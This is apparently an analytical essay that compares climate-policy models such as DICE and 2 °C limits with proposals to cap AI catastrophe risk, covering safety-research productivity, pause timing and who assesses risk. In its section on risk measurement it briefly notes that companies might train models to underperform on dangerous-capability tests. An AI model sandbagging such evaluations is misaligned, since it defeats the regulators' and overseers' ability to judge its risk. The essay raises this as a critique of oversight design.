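Barrage and Nordhaus argue that a model doesn't have to copy reality to be useful. A small model can show how sacrifices today trade off against consumption later, and modelers can run it many times to explore uncertainty.

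Explicit projections can also be checked and found wrong. The 1992 version of DICE projected 399 parts per million of CO2 and 1.17 °C of warming for 2015. The 2023 version gives 402 parts per million and 1.15 °C for that year. However, the 1992 projection of world output in 2100 was only about a seventh of the current one, partly because the two versions convert currencies differently. Barrage and Nordhaus call the history of their output projections "a complete disaster". The damage function has not been tested similarly, because the planet has not yet warmed by 3 °C.

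Jones's model of safety spending has the same advantage, because readers can use its published equations to find and correct the mistake of counting only one year's cost.

Gilbert Metcalf and James Stock gave a more practical defense in 2017, arguing that governments need some number for the harm from emissions when they write regulations. An agency that leaves it out is in effect treating the harm as zero, which a US appeals court had rejected in a 2008 case about fuel economy standards.

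Pindyck wants governments to act, and describes abatement as insurance against catastrophe. Pindyck's model for the analysis is the Cold War, when nobody had data on the chance of nuclear war. Analysts used plausible scenarios and rough probabilities, which still helped them judge arms control agreements. Jones's estimate of what people should pay to avoid a 1 percent risk from AI is closer to this method than to DICE. The estimate becomes harder to defend when Jones adds a formula for what the money would achieve.

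Later climate models also partly address the complaint about catastrophes. Cai describes versions of DICE in which warming can trigger irreversible changes, such as the collapse of an ice sheet, with a hazard rate like those in the AI models. Including five interacting risks of this kind raises the initial social cost of carbon nearly eightfold. But modelers still have to choose the hazard rates and the damage, so Pindyck's complaint about invented numbers applies to these models too.

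### Setting the limit first

A government that starts with a limit doesn't need a damage function. It needs only the cost curve, which Pindyck mostly left alone.

The United Kingdom switched to this method in 2009. Until then, officials valued emissions at the social cost of carbon. They now use "target-consistent" values, which are estimates of the marginal abatement cost of meeting the country's legal emissions targets. If the value is £280 a ton, an insulation program that saves carbon for £400 a ton looks too expensive, because the country could meet its target more cheaply in other ways.

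In 2021 the government set the central value at £241 a ton for 2020, rising to £378 for 2050, with a range of 50 percent either way. The value for 2030 was £280, compared with £70 in the 2009 figures. Inflation explains only a small part of that increase. Parliament had replaced its goal of an 80 percent cut in emissions by 2050 with net zero, and officials had revised their cost estimates. The official value could therefore rise without new evidence that emissions did more harm.

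The weakness of a fixed limit is that the analysis can't show whether the limit is worth meeting, so the judgment about damage becomes a political decision instead of part of an equation that critics can examine.

A limit also changes the timing of abatement. Falling costs give the planner little reason to wait in DICE's optimal policy, but good reason when total emissions are fixed, because a ton cut now could instead be cut later at lower cost. On the cheapest path, the carbon price rises at roughly the discount rate, like the price of oil from a limited stock.

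### What a 2 °C limit costs in DICE

Barrage and Nordhaus calculate the best policy with and without a 2 °C limit. These are the working paper's results.

| | Optimal policy | 2 °C limit |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon price, 2040 | $90 | $155 |
| Carbon price, 2060 | $148 | $306 |
| Control rate, 2060 | 46% | 73% |
| Control rate, 2100 | 76% | 99% |
| Social cost of carbon, 2020 | $53 | $85 |
| Present value of consumption | $6,373 trillion | $6,349 trillion |

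The limit raises the carbon price by 72 percent in 2040 and doubles it in 2060, but reduces the present value of consumption by only $24 trillion, or 0.4 percent. It keeps more than three quarters of the optimal policy's gain over current policies. If damages are three times as large as DICE assumes, the optimal policy holds warming in 2100 to 1.9 °C, so the limit should cost very little. A planner who distrusts the damage function could treat the $24 trillion as an insurance premium.

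A stricter limit can cost far more. Barrage and Nordhaus's model could meet a 1.5 °C limit only after they removed its restriction on how fast emissions fall. The carbon price then reached $400 in 2040, and the present value of the cost was almost $1 quadrillion, roughly 15 percent of all consumption in the model. A planner who treats a limit as absolute will pay any price to meet it, so it is important to estimate the cost before adopting the limit.

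Barrage and Nordhaus explain that a limit is equivalent to a damage function with a sharp kink. Damage rises gradually up to 2 °C, then so steeply that the planner never goes further. The social cost of carbon is higher in the 2 °C run because an extra ton emitted in 2020 uses up some of the warming still allowed, and somebody has to make an expensive cut later to compensate.

The kink also makes the cost curve more important. Suppose the backstop price in 2060 were twice as high as expected. A planner who follows the social cost of carbon would keep the carbon price near $148 and lower the control rate from 46 to about 30 percent, so spending on abatement would fall by a third. A planner who has to stay on the 2 °C path would still cut emissions by 73 percent, so the carbon price would double to about $610 and spending would also double.

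The same check is possible for AI. If the government limited the risk to 0.75 percent, down from 1 percent in Jones's baseline, meeting the limit would cost 10 percent of GDP a year for ten years on Jones's curve. Counting all ten years, this limit would be the best policy only if a life were worth about $60 million, rather than the $10 million Jones uses. No amount of spending could meet a limit below 0.5 percent, because spending can remove at most half of the risk.

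There is also less reason to expect thresholds in the harm from AI risk than in the harm from warming. An ice sheet may collapse at a certain temperature, but a 2 percent chance of extinction is twice as bad as a 1 percent chance. Weitzman showed in 1974 that quantity limits work better than taxes when the harm from each extra unit rises steeply. If each extra unit of risk does the same harm, his argument favors a tax on risk. A ceiling would need a different justification, such as doubts about putting a price on survival.

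### Promising a ceiling and a deadline

Gan applies the fixed-limit approach to AI, using the model of safety knowledge from the previous section. The regulator promises a risk ceiling, which keeps the total hazard at or below 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies. It also promises a development deadline, under which no level of capability arrives more than 12 months later than it would at full speed. Gan chose 12 months because a rival might need about that long to catch up.

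Whether the regulator can keep both promises depends on how productive safety research is:

1. Without any safety knowledge, operating the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling.
2. Safety knowledge S multiplies the hazard by e^(−S), so the lab needs S to reach ln 57, or about 4.05.
3. A lab that put all its compute into safety research would add about 0.236 to S each month, so it would need at least 17.2 months.
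4. Development takes 18 months at full speed and the deadline allows 12 more, for a total of 30.

No rule can therefore fulfill both promises unless research is at least 0.57 times (17.2/30) as productive as the forecasts in Gan's scenario imply.

Even productivity at 0.57 of the fitted value may not be enough, because a lab that spends all its compute on safety has none left for development. Gan therefore constructs a plan in which the lab spends a year entirely on safety research, then follows its original development path a year late. Compute has quadrupled by then, so development needs only 12.5 percent of it instead of half, and the rest goes to safety. This plan keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. Between 0.57 and 0.69, it is unknown whether any plan can keep both.

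The next table uses Gan's formula to show how much the minimum that any rule would require depends on the productivity the regulator can count on. The figures are new calculations, and workable rules may need more than the minimum.

| Productivity, relative to the fitted value | Lowest ceiling possible with a 12-month deadline | Shortest delay possible with a ceiling of 0.0492 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 a month | None |
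| 0.57 | 0.049 | 12 months |
| 0.5 | 0.08 | 16 months |
| 0.25 | 0.48 | 51 months |

Under a fixed ceiling, unproductive research leads to delay, much as an expensive backstop leads to a high carbon price under the 2 °C limit. Gan simulates a rule that slows the lab whenever it reaches the ceiling. The delay is 12 months at the fitted productivity, 25 months at half that productivity and 52 months at a quarter.

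The climate precedent is least helpful for choosing between an optimal budget and a fixed limit. A planner with a fixed limit has to rely on the cost curve, and for AI that curve is the productivity of safety research, which no one has measured.

With better evidence, the regulator could keep the promise at a much smaller loss to customers. A regulator who can rule out only research productivity below 0.69 needs the plan described above, under which customers get no service until month 30 and lose 13 percent of the value of their services over five years. At that productivity, the probability of catastrophe under the plan is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at the fitted productivity without regulation. If the regulator could rule out anything below the fitted productivity, customers could lose as little as 4.1 percent under a plan of this type. Both loss figures assume that early safety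 knowledge keeps its value. If half of it faded as models improved, the plan would require research to be more productive than the fitted value.

A monthly ceiling also limits total risk only loosely. A hazard of 0.0492 a month for 30 months gives a 77 percent probability of catastrophe, slightly more than the 75 percent without regulation. Gan's plan does far better because its hazard stays well below the ceiling most of the time. But a planner who cares about total risk should limit it directly, as a carbon budget limits total emissions.

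The ceiling can rule out the safest choice. In Gan's case where safety research triples in productivity and half of the early knowledge fades, the best 12-month pause starts at month 9.2 and lowers the probability of catastrophe by 47.9 percentage points, but it would break a ceiling of 0.15 a month near the end of development. The best pause that meets the ceiling starts at month 13.5 and lowers the probability by 43.2 points.

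The choice also depends on other countries. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, finds that when a foreign rival keeps racing, a monthly ceiling lowers the leading country's own risk but raises the world's. The ceiling slows the leader mostly at high levels of capability, which gives the rival time to catch up when models are very dangerous.

### Who measures the risk

Temperature measurements can show whether the world has passed 2 °C of warming, but the risk of an AI catastrophe has to be estimated, so a ceiling on that risk is only as reliable as the estimate.

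The monthly risk cap comes from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which gives 1 percent per company as an example. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would each estimate the risk from a company's plans for a coming period, and the regulator would take a weighted average of their estimates. The target in the example is a total risk of about 40 percent from three companies, which is roughly 1 percent a month each over 18 months. If slower development stretched the period to 30 months, the same cap would allow a total risk of 59 percent.

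The AI Futures Project compares its cap with the US aviation regulator's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Aviation regulators can test parts and study millions of flights, but an AI regulator would learn very little from the absence of a catastrophe, because a company whose true hazard was 5 percent a month, five times the cap, would have a 55 percent chance of getting through a year without one.

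Companies would therefore have reason and opportunity to influence the estimates. Suppose three assessors with equal weight put a company's monthly risk at 0.2, 0.5 and 5 percent. The average is 1.9 percent, which exceeds the cap. If the company persuades the most worried assessor to say 2 percent, the average falls to 0.9 percent and the company passes, although its models haven't changed. A company might also train its models to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities. And since the cap applies to each company separately, total risk could rise whenever a new company started developing AI.

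The AI Futures Project expects companies to put pressure on assessors, and warns that a government could use biased assessments to punish a company it disliked. It still considers a well-run risk cap the best option, because a company could meet it by using safer methods as well as by slowing down. But the institutions that would assess risk barely exist. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews one AI developer's proposed framework and finds that measurement methods, threshold definitions and assessor institutions are much less developed than the rest of the framework.

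Regulators could instead limit something they can measure. LawAI, a legal research group, argues that a threshold should be clear, verifiable and correlated with risk, and that computing power currently meets these criteria best, though imperfectly. The AI Futures Project suggests requiring companies to use at least 70 percent of their computing power for customers and 25 percent for safety research. Auditors could check these shares more easily than a probability, particularly if companies had to publish the research.

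Governments make a similar substitution when they turn a temperature goal into limits on emissions. They can do so because scientists know roughly how much warming a ton of CO2 causes. No such estimate exists for how safety compute affects the probability of catastrophe. Gan tests minimum shares of compute for safety under ten assumptions about how safety research works. The minimums lower the probability of catastrophe by 15 to 71 percentage points, depending on the assumption. If safety research achieves nothing, they raise it by 5.4 points because the lab spends longer operating dangerous models.
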